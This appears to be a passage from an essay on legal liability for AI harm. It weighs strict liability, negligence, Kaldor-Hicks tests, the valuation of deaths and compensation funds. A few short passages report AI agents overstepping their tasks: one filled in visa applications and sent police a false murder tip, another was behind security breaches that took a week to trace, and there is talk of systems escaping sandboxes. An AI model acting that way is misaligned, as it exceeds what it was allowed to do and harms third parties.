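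Strict liability can stop a worthwhile activity, either because the activity's price does not reflect its public benefits or because the developer cannot collect enough of what its users gain. Suppose an AI tool costs $20 million to build and nothing to run, and each user exposes strangers to $2 of expected harm. A million people value the tool at $20 and another million at $10. If they all use it, they get $30 million of value for $20 million of building costs and $4 million of harm, so the tool passes the test by $6 million. But a developer that has to set a single price can take in only $20 million, whether it charges $20 or $10. That covers the cost of building the tool but none of the damages, so nobody builds it under strict liability.

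A lack of insurance can cause a similar problem. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, warns that insurers are pulling back from AI. A small firm that cannot buy cover may give up a service whose gains exceed its expected harm, because one bad accident would bankrupt the firm.

A harmful activity can also continue if the people it harms do not know who harmed them. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* that an Anthropic agent tried to fill in visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the authorities only months later, apparently because it had just found the incidents in its logs. The police had treated the tip as spam, so the harm was slight, but a more serious mistake could have gone untraced in the same way.

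Suppose strangers in the errand example can trace only a quarter of their losses to an agent. A developer then expects to pay $1.50 in damages per errand without the $2 check and 75 cents with it. The check would save less than it costs, so the developer skips it and charges $11.50. Users buy all one million errands, which cause $6 million of harm, and strangers recover $1.5 million. The service appears to cover its costs, but the net gain is only $1.2 million, the same as under no liability. A developer too poor to pay for a very large loss can stay in business in much the same way.

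### Treating advanced AI like dynamite

American courts apply strict liability to a few activities they call ultrahazardous or abnormally dangerous, such as blasting, which sometimes throws debris where nobody expected, however careful the crew. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs among them. He thinks it poses a similar risk for digital infrastructure, because models are getting better at exploiting security holes and their safeguards will always be imperfect. He cites the OpenAI test, in which the company took nearly a week to realise that its own agents were responsible.

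Under Porcaro's proposal, the company hosting a model and the person using it might each be liable for the whole loss, so an injured third party could collect from whichever could pay. Judges and juries would not have to decipher the latest research to decide what a careful developer would have done. Porcaro hopes that large penalties would encourage better safeguards and stop AI companies from passing their costs to the public.

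Porcaro admits that a court might not agree. Courts have traditionally identified ultrahazardous activities by their risk of physical harm, and the 2026 breaches involved data. The activity must also be uncommon. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), by the business law professor Deven Desai, suggests how some AI could meet this requirement. Chatbots are common, but most people cannot obtain a system that escapes from its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Desai also compares such an escape to the burst reservoir in *Rylands*.

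Other lawyers are less hopeful. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by Axios, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes strict liability as workable, but notes that tort law has generally not moved in that direction. The analogy with dynamite is also imperfect because, as *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out, dynamite does its damage within fairly predictable limits. AI's harms are less predictable, which makes them harder to insure and gives developers more scope to plead ignorance, but this is hardly a reason to think AI less dangerous.

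In October 2026 Kahn listed three possible drawbacks of strict liability: it might not work, it could curtail open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The open-source objection seems the most serious. A developer that gives a model away collects nothing from the people who gain from it, so it could not pay damages out of those gains, however large. Keating's principle may answer this objection, because it places the cost on those who profit, which for a free model would often be the deployer. A developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to run the service itself, where it can control the risk. This could reduce competition, though it might also prevent some accidents.

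Strict liability also leaves open which firm should pay. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks both support holding developers financially responsible under existing law. But few precedents settle how to divide the damages when a developer built the model and somebody else told it what to do. The person harmed has less reason to care about the division than the two firms do, as long as one of them pays.

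### The charge that fairness can hurt everyone

Kaplow and Shavell (1999) make the best-known objection to arguments like these in *The Conflict between Notions of Fairness and the Pareto Principle*. They define a notion of fairness as any principle that gives weight to something other than people's well-being, and argue that anyone who holds one must sometimes favour a rule that makes everyone worse off.

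They ask us to imagine identical drivers, each as likely to cause an accident as to suffer one. Suppose an analyst thinks negligence is fairer than strict liability, because only the careless should pay, and gives this fairness a weight of 5. Each driver's well-being is 100 under negligence and 90 under strict liability, so the analyst chooses negligence, which is also better for every driver. If negligence then becomes more expensive to administer and well-being under it falls to 88, every driver would be better off by 2 under strict liability. The analyst still chooses negligence, because 5 is more than 2. A smaller weight does not remove the problem. With a weight of 1, it arises when well-being under negligence is 89.5.

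The arithmetic is right, and Kaplow and Shavell conclude from it that a person who accepts the Pareto principle cannot consistently give any weight to fairness, even in cases where people are not unanimous. They ask to whom a rule is fair if it hurts everyone. But they concede that reason alone does not show it is wrong to choose such a rule. Somebody who gives fairness a weight of 5 will never accept a loss of more than 5 for its sake, and might consider a loss of that size reasonable.

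Unlike these drivers, strangers bear the risk of AI agents without imposing a similar one. In a later essay on their book *Fairness versus Welfare*, Kaplow and Shavell accept that fairness and the Pareto principle do not typically conflict in such cases. They reply that a principle should be judged in simple, symmetrical cases, and that the Golden Rule and Rawls's veil of ignorance both require us to imagine ourselves in one. But imagining an equal chance of being anyone repeats the second position's argument. In the errand example, that argument favoured negligence even though each non-user expected to lose 60 cents by it, and imagining that they might have been users does not compensate them for that loss.

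The charge does apply to strangers when the public benefit is so large that even non-users expect to do better under a negligence rule. Insisting on payment would then make everyone worse off in expectation, unless a cheaply funded subsidy could preserve both the errands and the payments.

Geistfeld (2003), in *Economic Analysis in a Unified Conception of Tort Law*, argues that a rule protecting people's rights can satisfy the Pareto principle. He gives physical security priority over other people's freedom to act, as tort law traditionally has, and lets economists look for the best rule within that limit. In his view, rules that merely minimise costs satisfy the principle only in form. He also observes that cost-benefit analysis cannot determine who initially holds which rights, because prices depend on how those rights are allocated.

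In the errand example, whether ordinary strict liability is a Pareto improvement depends on the starting point. Compared with a world that has no AI agents, it is the only one of the four rules in the original table that leaves nobody worse off. Users gain $3 million and strangers lose nothing, so the service and the payments together are a Pareto improvement. But if agents already run under negligence, switching to strict liability costs users $2.2 million, and they could object to it on Pareto grounds. Choosing between these starting points means deciding whether strangers had a right to be left alone before the agents arrived.

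## Whether money can measure deaths and large losses

Whether strangers had a right to be left alone also affects the calculation in the Kaldor-Hicks test. The errand example priced every accident at $6,000 and assumed that this sum would fully compensate the stranger. That is a fair assumption for a server that somebody has to rebuild. For a larger loss, the price can depend on who holds the right, and for a death there may be no price.

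### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

Economists can put a price on a loss in two ways. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to avoid the loss, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to accept it. The two amounts are close when money can replace what is lost. A company that could rebuild a database for $50,000 would pay about that much to prevent the damage and would want about that much to allow it.

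The gap between what people would pay to avoid a loss and what they would accept to bear it widens as losses grow, because people cannot pay more than they have but can ask for any amount. For this reason Lozada, in *Problems with Cost-Benefit Analysis due to WATP's inequality with WTA*, calls the first amount "willingness and ability to pay".

Suppose a woman owns $100,000, and a given percentage change in her wealth matters equally to her however rich she is. The table shows how much she would pay to avoid various harms and how much money she would need to accept them.

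| Harm as bad for her as losing | Would pay | Would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of her wealth | $1,000 | $1,010 |
| 10% of her wealth | $10,000 | $11,100 |
| 50% of her wealth | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| 90% of her wealth | $90,000 | $900,000 |

In the last row, the harm leaves her as badly off as someone with a tenth of her money, so she needs ten times her original wealth to get back to where she started. Standard theory predicts this for a consistent person, but real gaps are often wider than the theory can explain, according to Hammitt (2015), in *Implications of the WTP–WTA Disparity for Benefit–Cost Analysis*.

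Suppose a developer would gain $5 million by deploying a system that exposes the people of a town to a serious risk. The residents would together pay at most $2 million to avoid the risk, but would need $9 million to accept it. If the law gives them a right to be free of the risk, deployment fails the test because the developer could not pay them $9 million out of a $5 million gain. If the law instead gives the developer a right to deploy, a ban also fails, because the residents would pay at most $2 million and the developer would lose $5 million.

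So the test supports whichever rule is already in force. As Geistfeld points out, prices depend on who holds the rights, and a liability rule is supposed to determine who holds them.

Hicks's version of the test does not help. HET Website's *The Paretian System* explains that Hicks asked whether the losers could bribe the gainers to call off the change. If the residents hold the right, they can offer at most $2 million to a developer that expects $5 million, so the bribe fails and the deployment passes Hicks's test. From the same starting point, it fails Kaldor's. Hammitt argues that when different people bear the costs and get the benefits, it is more useful to ask whether the benefits to some justify the harms to others than to argue about which valuation to use. This advice applies to most of the cases here, because the users who benefit are usually not the strangers who are harmed.

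Strict liability has the same problem, because a court has to put a figure on the harm. If it awards $2 million, the developer deploys the system and keeps $3 million, but if it awards $9 million, the developer gives up the project. If the residents had a right to be left alone, the court should award $9 million, because the developer would have had to pay them that much to agree.

### Changes that pass in both directions

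In the town example, both deployment and a ban fail the test. Scitovsky found in 1941 that a change and its reversal can also both pass. Interfluidity's *Welfare economics* illustrates this with wine and bourbon. Eve distils bourbon but would swap two bottles of it for one of wine. Adam makes wine but would swap two bottles of it for one of bourbon. The council considers rezoning some cornfields as vineyards, which would make Adam the richer of the two. With invented quantities, the situations with and without the rezoning look like this.

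| | Eve has | Adam has | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornfields | 6 wine, 6 bourbon | 6 bourbon | 6 wine, 12 bourbon |
| Vineyards | 6 wine | 6 wine, 6 bourbon | 12 wine, 6 bourbon |

With the cornfields, Eve's bottles are worth 9 bottles of wine to her. After the rezoning, Adam could let her have 10 bottles of wine and keep 2 bottles of wine and 6 of bourbon. Both would then be better off, so the rezoning passes the test. But once the vineyards are in place, Adam's bottles are worth 9 bottles of bourbon to him. If the council brought back the cornfields, Adam could have 10 bottles of bourbon, and Eve could have 6 bottles of wine and 2 of bourbon. Both would again be better off, so undoing the rezoning also passes the test.

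Scitovsky called this an "absurd result" and proposed a double test, under which a change is an improvement only if it passes the Kaldor-Hicks test and its reversal fails. By that test, neither the rezoning nor its reversal is an improvement. But Terence Gorman found in 1955 that the double test can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

Paul Samuelson proposed a stricter standard in 1950. One situation is better than another only if, for every way of dividing what the second offers, some division of what the first offers would make everyone better off. Neither the cornfields nor the vineyards meet this standard, because Eve would prefer the vineyards if she owned everything and Adam would prefer the cornfields if he did. Samuelson's standard avoids contradictions but leaves many ordinary choices unranked.

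In the errand example, strict liability does meet Samuelson's standard. Every gain and loss there is a sum of money, and if dividing the money costs nothing, strict liability leaves $0.8 million more than negligence does, however people divide it.

In practice, economists usually add up people's compensating variations instead of working out who could have which goods. A person's compensating variation is the amount of money that would cancel their gain or loss at the prices after the change. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that the sum of these amounts can be positive even when the gainers could not compensate the losers.

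Suppose there are only 6 bottles of wine and 6 of bourbon. Eve has all the wine and 3 bottles of bourbon, and Adam has the other 3 bottles of bourbon. A change in the law then moves income to Adam, who ends up with all the bourbon and 3 bottles of wine, leaving Eve with 3 bottles of wine. Bourbon now sells for $2 and wine for $1, and these prices match Adam's tastes because he buys both. His bottles cost $15, and $6 would have kept him as well off as before, so he gains $9. Eve has $3 worth of wine and would need $7.50 worth to be as well off as before, so she loses $4.50.

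The total is a gain of $4.50, although nobody has produced an extra bottle. Adam cannot compensate Eve and stay ahead, because $7.50 would have to buy seven and a half bottles of wine and there are only six. If she tried to buy them, the price would rise. The same reasoning also shows a gain of $4.50 from reversing the change. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law describes contradictions like Boadway's as the rule when relative prices change and people switch from more expensive goods to cheaper ones. Blackorby and Donaldson (1990), in *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations*, also objected to the ethical judgements behind the sum.

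These problems matter little when losses are modest and relative prices barely change. Raising the price of an errand from $12 to $15 has almost no effect on the price of bread or rent, and most people who lose a few hundred dollars keep buying much the same things. For an ordinary dispute over a hacked booking system, adding up dollars is probably good enough.

Money is a less safe measure for a rule that affects the whole economy, such as one that decided how quickly AI replaced human workers. Montesano (2007) describes an extreme case, which he calls the Croesus paradox, in *The Compensation Principle and the National Income Test*. In an economy with plenty of corn and very little gold, gold is expensive. If the economy swapped most of its corn for a large amount of gold, its wealth measured at the old prices would rise while people starved.

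Applied economists still run into these difficulties. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that ranking policies by average compensating variation can produce cycles. *Incorporating Social Welfare in Program-Evaluation and Treatment Choice* (2021) uses a different measure that avoids reversals like Scitovsky's.

### Putting a price on a death

Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, applied the test to a project that kills somebody. Leaving aside money left to heirs, no finite sum can compensate a person for immediate death, because the dead cannot spend it. The project's cost is therefore infinite, and the project fails the test however large its benefits. Yet a project that spared millions of people great suffering might be worth doing even if it was certain to kill one person.

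Economists had already found a way around this difficulty, a method Broome traced to E. J. Mishan. Planners can seldom identify in advance the people a project will kill, and people do accept money for small risks. Suppose a new system exposes a million people to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, and each would accept $100 to bear it. The expected number of deaths is 10, and total compensation is $100 million. The compensation per expected death, $10 million, is the value of a statistical life. If the developer and its users gain $150 million, the system passes the test.

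Broome thought this trick took advantage of people's ignorance. He imagined that a computer had put the names of the people who would die into a sealed box. The project passes unless someone opens the box, in which case it fails by an infinite margin. In another of his cases, a government plans to close the only treatment centre for a rare and fatal disease. It knows from laboratory tests who has the disease but has not told them, so it can still compensate them cheaply for what they believe is a small risk. He also noted that the method favours a project that will kill a thousand unknown people over one that will kill a single known person.

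He concluded that the right time to value a project is ex post, when its effects are settled. In the example above, about 10 particular people will die, and each would have accepted $100 only because they did not know they would be among them. The government does not know who will die either, but it knows that those people would have refused any sum had they known.

Defenders of the method can reply that people regularly run small risks for money and would object to being stopped. A builder who takes a slightly more dangerous job for higher wages has made a reasonable decision, even if he later falls. The second position's argument from consent depends on cases like this. Valuing small risks also avoids much of the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept, since the compensation is small relative to a person's wealth. *Reference-Dependence Effects in Benefit Assessment* reports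 no evidence that the starting point significantly affects labour-market estimates of the value of a statistical life.

This is a good reply when the person at risk gets the money, as the builder does. A stranger who received $100 before the system went live would at least have something in return for the risk. Under the bare Kaldor-Hicks test nobody pays the $100, so a stranger who dies gets nothing beforehand and cannot be compensated afterwards.

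The price also stops working as the risk to each person grows. In a later lecture, Broome (2022), in *How to value a person's life*, explained that compensation has to rise faster than the risk, because the person becomes less and less likely to be around to spend it. The woman with $100,000 can illustrate this. If she has no heirs and would accept $10 million per unit of risk for tiny risks, the compensation she needs for a probability of death p is

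$100,000 × (e^(100p / (1 − p)) − 1)

where 100 is the $10 million divided by her wealth.

| Risk of death | Compensation she needs | Risk × $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,500 | $10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $175,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 20 | $19 million | $500,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $6.7 billion | $1 million |

Feldman (1997), in *Probabilistic Value of Life vs. Deterministic Value of Time*, found a similar gap in a model of a person who does care about heirs. Someone whose behaviour implied a statistical life worth $5 million would need an extra $67.5 million in their estate to be indifferent between living and dying. Oddly, the value of a person's statistical life in this model falls as they care more about their heirs, and it can reach zero. Feldman took this as a reason not to base social policy on the value of a statistical life.

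Since the compensation people demand rises faster than the risk, the test ranks a given number of expected deaths as worse when the risk falls on a few people than when it falls on many. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board reasoned this way about radiation leaks in 1982, and preferred deaths spread across the country to deaths among a plant's neighbours. Broome agrees that spreading a risk can be fairer, but he thinks the compensation figures match this only by coincidence. The same figures put less value on saving lives in poor countries than in rich ones, because poorer people will accept less for a given risk. A developer that relied on them would find it cheaper to endanger strangers there.

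According to Feldman, courts usually value a life by the person's lost earnings, while many studies put the value of a statistical life roughly ten times higher. Suppose a precaution costs $30,000 and cuts the chance of a death by 1 in 100. At $10 million per life, it prevents $100,000 of expected harm, so the Hand formula requires it. But if a court would award only $1 million for the death, the precaution saves a strictly liable developer only $10,000 in expected damages, so the developer skips it.

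### Disasters that kill many people

Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people in a country of 300 million. It can be expected to kill 100 people a year, and each resident faces a risk of 1 in 3 million. At $10 million per statistical life, each would accept about $3.33 a year to bear that risk, or $1 billion in total. If the developer and its users gain $3 billion a year, the system passes the test.

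The figure would be the same for a system that killed about 100 scattered people every year. Broome's objection is strongest against the scattered deaths, because some people will almost certainly die and no payment could compensate them for dying. With the disaster, nobody dies in 9,999 years out of 10,000, so people are gambling on whether anybody will die. A resident who accepted $3.33 a year for that gamble might have chosen sensibly.

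However, the payment can do this only if it comes before the disaster. Afterwards, damages can go to the victims' heirs but not to the million people who died, and if the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Strict liability pays after the harm, so it cannot provide the compensation on which the test's approval rests.

The $3.33 also omits much of the loss, because it is the price each person puts on their own death, and a disaster would kill many of their relatives and neighbours at the same time. Greaves (2014), in *The social disvalue of premature deaths*, lists the effects of a single death on other people, including bereavement and the family's lost income, and argues that these effects, some of which may be benefits, could be as large as the loss to the person who died. When a million people die at once, the total effect on others is unlikely to be simply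 a million times the effect of one death.

If each resident's chance of dying were 1 in 10, compensation at the table's $6.7 billion would exceed anything an economy could produce, and the system would fail the test. That would not prove that deploying it was wrong. Broome compared the problem to running a compensation test with roses instead of money. No number of roses would make up for a major loss, and many worthwhile projects would fail only because roses are a poor measure. In his view, a project that passes is good if the losers actually receive compensation, but a project that fails may be good or bad. For a system that might kill a large share of the population, somebody has to weigh the deaths against the benefits in another way.

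Greaves describes one alternative, weighting each person's money by how much it is worth to them. Money is worth nothing to someone who is dead, so the infinite compensation no longer produces an infinite cost. Broome prefers to count the years of life that people lose, adjusted for how good those years would have been. Both methods require comparing one person's well-being with another's, which Kaldor devised his test to avoid.

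## Whether the losers are paid by another route

Money could compensate for many of the losses that AI agents cause, such as a wrecked server or a lost booking, if somebody pays. Economists who would choose the efficient liability rule and leave fairness to taxes and insurance expect an institution other than the injurer to pay. Governments have set up several such institutions. They have served some accident victims rather better than they served workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, who were the kind of loser Kaldor had in mind and were compensated poorly.

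### Workers who lost their jobs to trade

Trade Adjustment Assistance is a United States programme meant to turn Kaldor's hypothetical compensation into real payments. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) begins the programme's history with Kaldor's 1939 article. Congress created it in 1962, when President Kennedy wanted to lower tariffs. Workers who could show that imports under a trade agreement were the main cause of their job loss could get up to 75 per cent of their old wage, including unemployment insurance, for a year, or longer if they retrained.

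In more than six years, officials received 26 applications and approved none. In 1974 Congress loosened the conditions and gave officials 60 days to decide each case. Between 1975 and 1981, 1.3 million workers qualified. The Reagan administration was stricter, and the approval rate fell from 81 per cent in 1980 to below 15 per cent in 1981 and 1982.

The surge in Chinese imports, especially after 2000, was a much larger test. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared 722 local areas across the United States between 1990 and 2007. Where Chinese imports rose by an extra $1,000 per worker, earnings fell by about $549 a year for each working-age adult. Government payments rose by about $58 a year per resident, mostly through general programmes.

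| Payment | Rise per resident per year |
|---|---|
| Medical benefits | $18.27 |
| Social Security retirement | $10.00 |
| Disability insurance | $8.40 |
| Federal income assistance | $7.20 |
| Education and training | $3.71 |
| Unemployment insurance | $3.42 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | $0.23 |
| All payments, including some not listed | $57.73 |

Several of these estimates are imprecise, including the one for Trade Adjustment Assistance. The $58 is an average over all residents, including children and pensioners, so it is not directly comparable with the $549. If two thirds of residents are of working age, the $58 is equivalent to about $87 per working-age adult, or 16 per cent of the lost earnings, and Trade Adjustment Assistance is equivalent to about 35 cents, or one dollar for every $1,600 lost.

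The actual shortfall was probably somewhat smaller, because people paid less tax on their reduced earnings and could buy cheaper goods. The study compared places that were more and less exposed to imports, so it cannot show whether the whole country gained enough to pass the Kaldor-Hicks test. If it did, most of the compensation that the test treats as possible was not paid in these places.

Hicks hoped that losers would come out ahead given enough time, but nearly two decades after the surge began, many of these workers had not. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) found that by 2013 the exposed places had gained as many jobs outside manufacturing as they had lost in it. But the new jobs went largely to young people and immigrants, and many paid less. In 2019 the original manufacturing workers still earned less than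 similar workers elsewhere, although the best-paid third had nearly caught up. *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) found that few of the new jobs went to former manufacturing workers, who mostly stayed where they were as they grew older.

Trade Adjustment Assistance may have helped the people it reached. A 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department, which Leibenluft describes, estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant, partly because people earned less while they trained. That figure leaves out any benefit from making freer trade politically possible, and the study covered only four years, which included a deep recession. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) compares similar workers who did and did not get help, using the fact that some officials approved applications more readily than others. Approved workers earned $50,000 more over ten years,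 although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period.

A later addition, wage insurance, paid workers over 50 part of the difference in wages when they took a lower-paid job. According to Leibenluft, a study of people just above and below the age limit found that the insurance raised earnings by $18,000 over four years and brought the government more revenue than it cost.

More seriously, the programme missed most of the losers. Chinese competition eliminated up to 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but between 2004 and 2006 the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year, including those who had lost their jobs to imports from other countries. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, it has been unable to accept new workers since 1 July 2022 because its legal authority ran out. The Department of Labor (2022) estimated that this would affect nearly 100,000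 workers a year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *TAA Modernization Act* (2026), a bill drafted in March, would revive the programme and let a single worker apply on behalf of a group.

In one respect, AI victims have a stronger case for payment than workers who lose their jobs to cheaper competitors. Those workers have usually suffered no legal wrong, while a patient whose records an agent takes may have. Governments may therefore be more willing to pay the patient. But a fund for AI harm would share two of the trade programme's difficulties: somebody would have to decide what caused each loss, and legislators would have to keep the fund going. Leibenluft suggests avoiding the first difficulty for workers by making most help available to everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause.

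### Four ways to pay accident victims

A lawsuit can in principle make the injurer pay the victim's whole loss. Shavell cites estimates that costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives, which would mean that at most half of the money reaches victims. Cases can take years. Victims get nothing if their loss is too small to sue over, if they cannot find out who harmed them, or, under negligence, if the injurer was careful.

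The US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program replaced many lawsuits against vaccine makers. In the early 1980s so many people sued over a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough that by 1984 only one American company still made it. Congress created the programme in 1986. Claimants have to link the injury to the vaccine but do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless or the vaccine defective. A tax on each dose funds the programme, which has paid out more than $4 billion.

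The US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program pays claimants' lawyers separately, so victims keep their whole award. But it caps payments for pain and suffering at $250,000, and most claimants must apply within three years of their first symptoms. The law set a target of 240 days for a first decision, though disputed cases often take much longer. People whose illness has no clear link to a vaccine may get nothing even if the vaccine did cause it.

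The tax on vaccines makes this compensation programme a good example of gainers paying losers. Almost everyone who pays the tax also gets the protection of a vaccine and runs the small risk of injury. But strangers harmed by AI agents might not use those agents themselves.

Workers' compensation is older and much broader. In the United States, employers generally have to insure their staff against injury at work, whoever was at fault, and in return employees give up most rights to sue their employer. The insurance pays medical bills and part of the lost wages, but nothing for pain. It usually pays while the worker is still recovering. It leaves out most independent contractors and any bystander who works for somebody else.

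Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, see much the same trade-off in several countries' no-fault schemes. These schemes pay faster than courts and cost less to run, but they usually cover only part of the loss and can encourage carelessness. A scheme can reduce these problems by investigating each accident or letting the insurer recover its money from a careless injurer, but that makes it slower and more expensive.

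No-fault car insurance shows that avoiding the courts does not guarantee lower costs. In twelve American states, people injured in a crash claim from their own insurer and can generally sue another driver only over serious injuries. A RAND Corporation study found that the system had not reduced costs as its supporters hoped, because medical claims rose sharply, according to Insurance Journal (2010). Insurance Journal reported later that month that injury costs under no-fault were 12 per cent higher than under ordinary liability insurance in 1987 and 73 per cent higher by 2004. Some of the extra money may have paid for treatment that victims needed and would not otherwise have had.

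Some evidence also suggests that no-fault rules make people less careful. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities*, studied the American states from 1970 to 1998 and estimated that no-fault laws raised traffic deaths by about 6 per cent. They also found that more insurance led to more deaths, presumably because insured drivers had less to lose. Earlier studies of no-fault laws had conflicting results. One found that the laws had no effect on fatal accidents and perhaps slightly increased other injuries.

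If the 6 per cent estimate is right, a state with 1,000 road deaths a year would have 60 more under a no-fault law. At $10 million per statistical life, that is a loss of $600 million a year, and the law would have to save more than that in other ways to pass the Kaldor-Hicks test.

Drivers have a reason to be careful even if nobody can sue them, because a crash can kill them too. A developer whose agent harms strangers usually faces no comparable risk. Removing liability might therefore reduce developers' care more than drivers', although developers also have to think about regulators and their reputation.

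### Who has to pay the victim

Many people who believe that a victim must be compensated do not mind whether the money comes from the injurer. *Who Foots the Bill?* (Tran 2025) gives a version of this argument. It separates liability's purpose of making firms careful from its purpose of compensating the people they harm, and a legal system could pursue each by a different method. For example, it could fine a careless developer and pay the victim from a public fund. Weinrib would object that the developer still owed the victim a debt, but the victim would have been compensated.

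This arrangement is compatible with the Kaldor-Hicks test, but a fund does not necessarily collect from the gainers. The errand example shows why the source of the money matters. Each errand causes $6 of expected harm, or $3 if the developer pays $2 for a check. Suppose ten developers of equal size sell the service, and a fund that costs nothing to run compensates every harmed stranger in full. Suppose also that nobody can sue and no regulator requires the check.

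| Source of the fund's money | Check | Price | Errands | Users' gain | Taxpayers' cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General taxes | No | $10 | 1,000,000 | $7.2m | $6m | $1.2m |
| Same charge on every errand | No | $16 | 600,000 | $2.4m | 0 | $2.4m |
| Charge based on each developer's risk | Yes | $15 | 600,000 | $3m | 0 | $3m |

If general taxes fund the compensation, developers pay for none of the harm, so the net gain is the same as under no liability. Strangers also pay for much of their own compensation. If 3 million people share the $6 million bill equally, each pays $2, including the 2 million who never use the service. Their expected harm was also $2, so on average they gain nothing. The fund does protect the few who suffer a large loss, as ordinary insurance would.

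If every errand carries the same charge, users pay for the harm, but no developer buys the check. A developer that spent $2 on it would reduce its own errands' harm by $3 but would receive only 30 cents of that saving, because the other nine developers would share the rest. Basing the charge on each developer's own risk solves this problem and gives the same result as strict liability.

A fund of this kind could be worth having even where lawsuits are too expensive. In the example, strict liability paid strangers $1.8 million and lost its advantage over negligence once legal costs passed about 45 cents per dollar paid. A fund that cost 20 cents per dollar paid to run would leave a net gain of $2.64 million, compared with $2.2 million under negligence, and would also pay strangers. But the fund would have to work out each developer's risk, and it may not have the information to do that.

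### Proposals for AI funds

Tran proposes a public fund to compensate people harmed in regulatory sandboxes, where a government relaxes some of its usual rules and lets firms test new technology under supervision. Claimants would have to show that the AI system caused the harm, but not that anybody was at fault. Tran thinks the state should pay because it designs the programme, supervises the tests and promotes AI for the public good, much as it promotes vaccination. Relaxed rules can also hurt a victim's chances in court, because it is harder to show that a firm was careless if it did what the regulator allowed.

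Existing programmes usually leave the cost with the firms. The European Union's AI Act makes firms liable for harm to third parties during sandbox tests, and Utah's programme explicitly excludes state liability. Tran would keep firms liable alongside the fund, which should give them a reason to be careful, and would use the record of claims to warn regulators about dangerous systems. Tran leaves the design to each country, including how to split the cost between the fund and the firms. If the fund paid claims and recovered nothing from the firms, they would have less to lose from a careless test.

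The case for using public money is also weaker for a commercial agent than for a vaccine. Tran (2026) writes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that it is unresolved why the public should underwrite private risks in fields that do not clearly produce public goods. Tran also points out that victims in another country may not know which country's law applies or where to claim, a problem that a national fund would not solve by itself.

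Erdélyi and Erdélyi would make the AI industry pay into a fund modelled on the guarantee schemes that protect bank customers when a bank fails. Developers would have to join, because in a voluntary scheme the safest firms might leave and the riskiest remain. They would pay in advance, with riskier firms paying more, an arrangement that resembles the last row of the table. The fund would help people who could not win a lawsuit because nobody could have foreseen the harm, and people for whom suing would be too difficult or expensive. Anyone who accepted its offer would give up the right to sue.

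They combine this with a change to negligence that would make developers less careful. Under their version of the Hand formula, a developer would be negligent only if

P × L > B + U

where U is the social benefit of AI. Applied to the errand example, the check prevents $3 of harm and costs $2, so the ordinary formula requires it. With a public benefit of $3 per errand, the right-hand side rises to $5 and the developer could skip the check. But a checked errand brings the public the same $3, so the benefit is no reason to go without the check. Only benefits that a precaution would actually sacrifice, such as research that it slows down, belong in the formula.

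The legal scholar Pearl makes a more limited proposal, for self-driving cars. As Erdélyi and Erdélyi describe it, buyers and sellers would pay a tax on each car into a fund that would fully compensate people injured by the cars and the families of people killed. Manufacturers could choose whether to join, but those that did would have to pay their share of the tax, share data and help improve their designs. Victims could choose between the fund and a lawsuit. The fund suits strangers well, because a pedestrian who had never bought such a car could claim, and the people who gained from the cars would pay. But it would not cover property damage, and a flat tax on sales would give a manufacturer little financial reason to make safer cars than its competitors.

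*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is a broader survey. The "stick" is ordinary liability, the "carrot" is protection from liability in return for safety measures, and the "net" is a no-fault fund. Developers would contribute to the fund, and victims would have to show only that an agent caused a type of harm on a published list, such as an unauthorised payment or a disruption to their business.

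Haykel sees practical problems with a common fund. There is little data for calculating contributions, AI agents can cause many kinds of harm, and developers may take less care if the fund pays for their mistakes. To address these problems, Haykel suggests a national system for reporting incidents and a trial of the fund in one field, perhaps covering unauthorised payments by financial agents. Haykel also suggests protecting developers from lawsuits only if they join the fund and accept outside audits.

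The most promising model in the survey is probably the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which pays victims when the company responsible cannot or will not, and then tries to recover the money from the company. A similar fund for AI could quickly pay a stranger harmed by an AI agent and then bill the developer. If it recovered every dollar, developers would have the same reason to be careful as under strict liability. The fund would need another source of money, such as a charge on AI services, when the developer was bankrupt or could not be identified.

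### Who could claim today

Some people harmed by AI can already claim from a scheme created for another purpose. If an AI system controlling a warehouse robot injures an employee, workers' compensation should cover the injury. People hurt by a self-driving car in one of the twelve no-fault states can generally claim from car insurance without showing that the software was at fault. New Zealand's public scheme covers almost every kind of accidental injury, so it would probably cover someone physically injured by an AI system there. If an AI agent used an American's credit card without permission, the cardholder could normally get the bank to cancel the charge.

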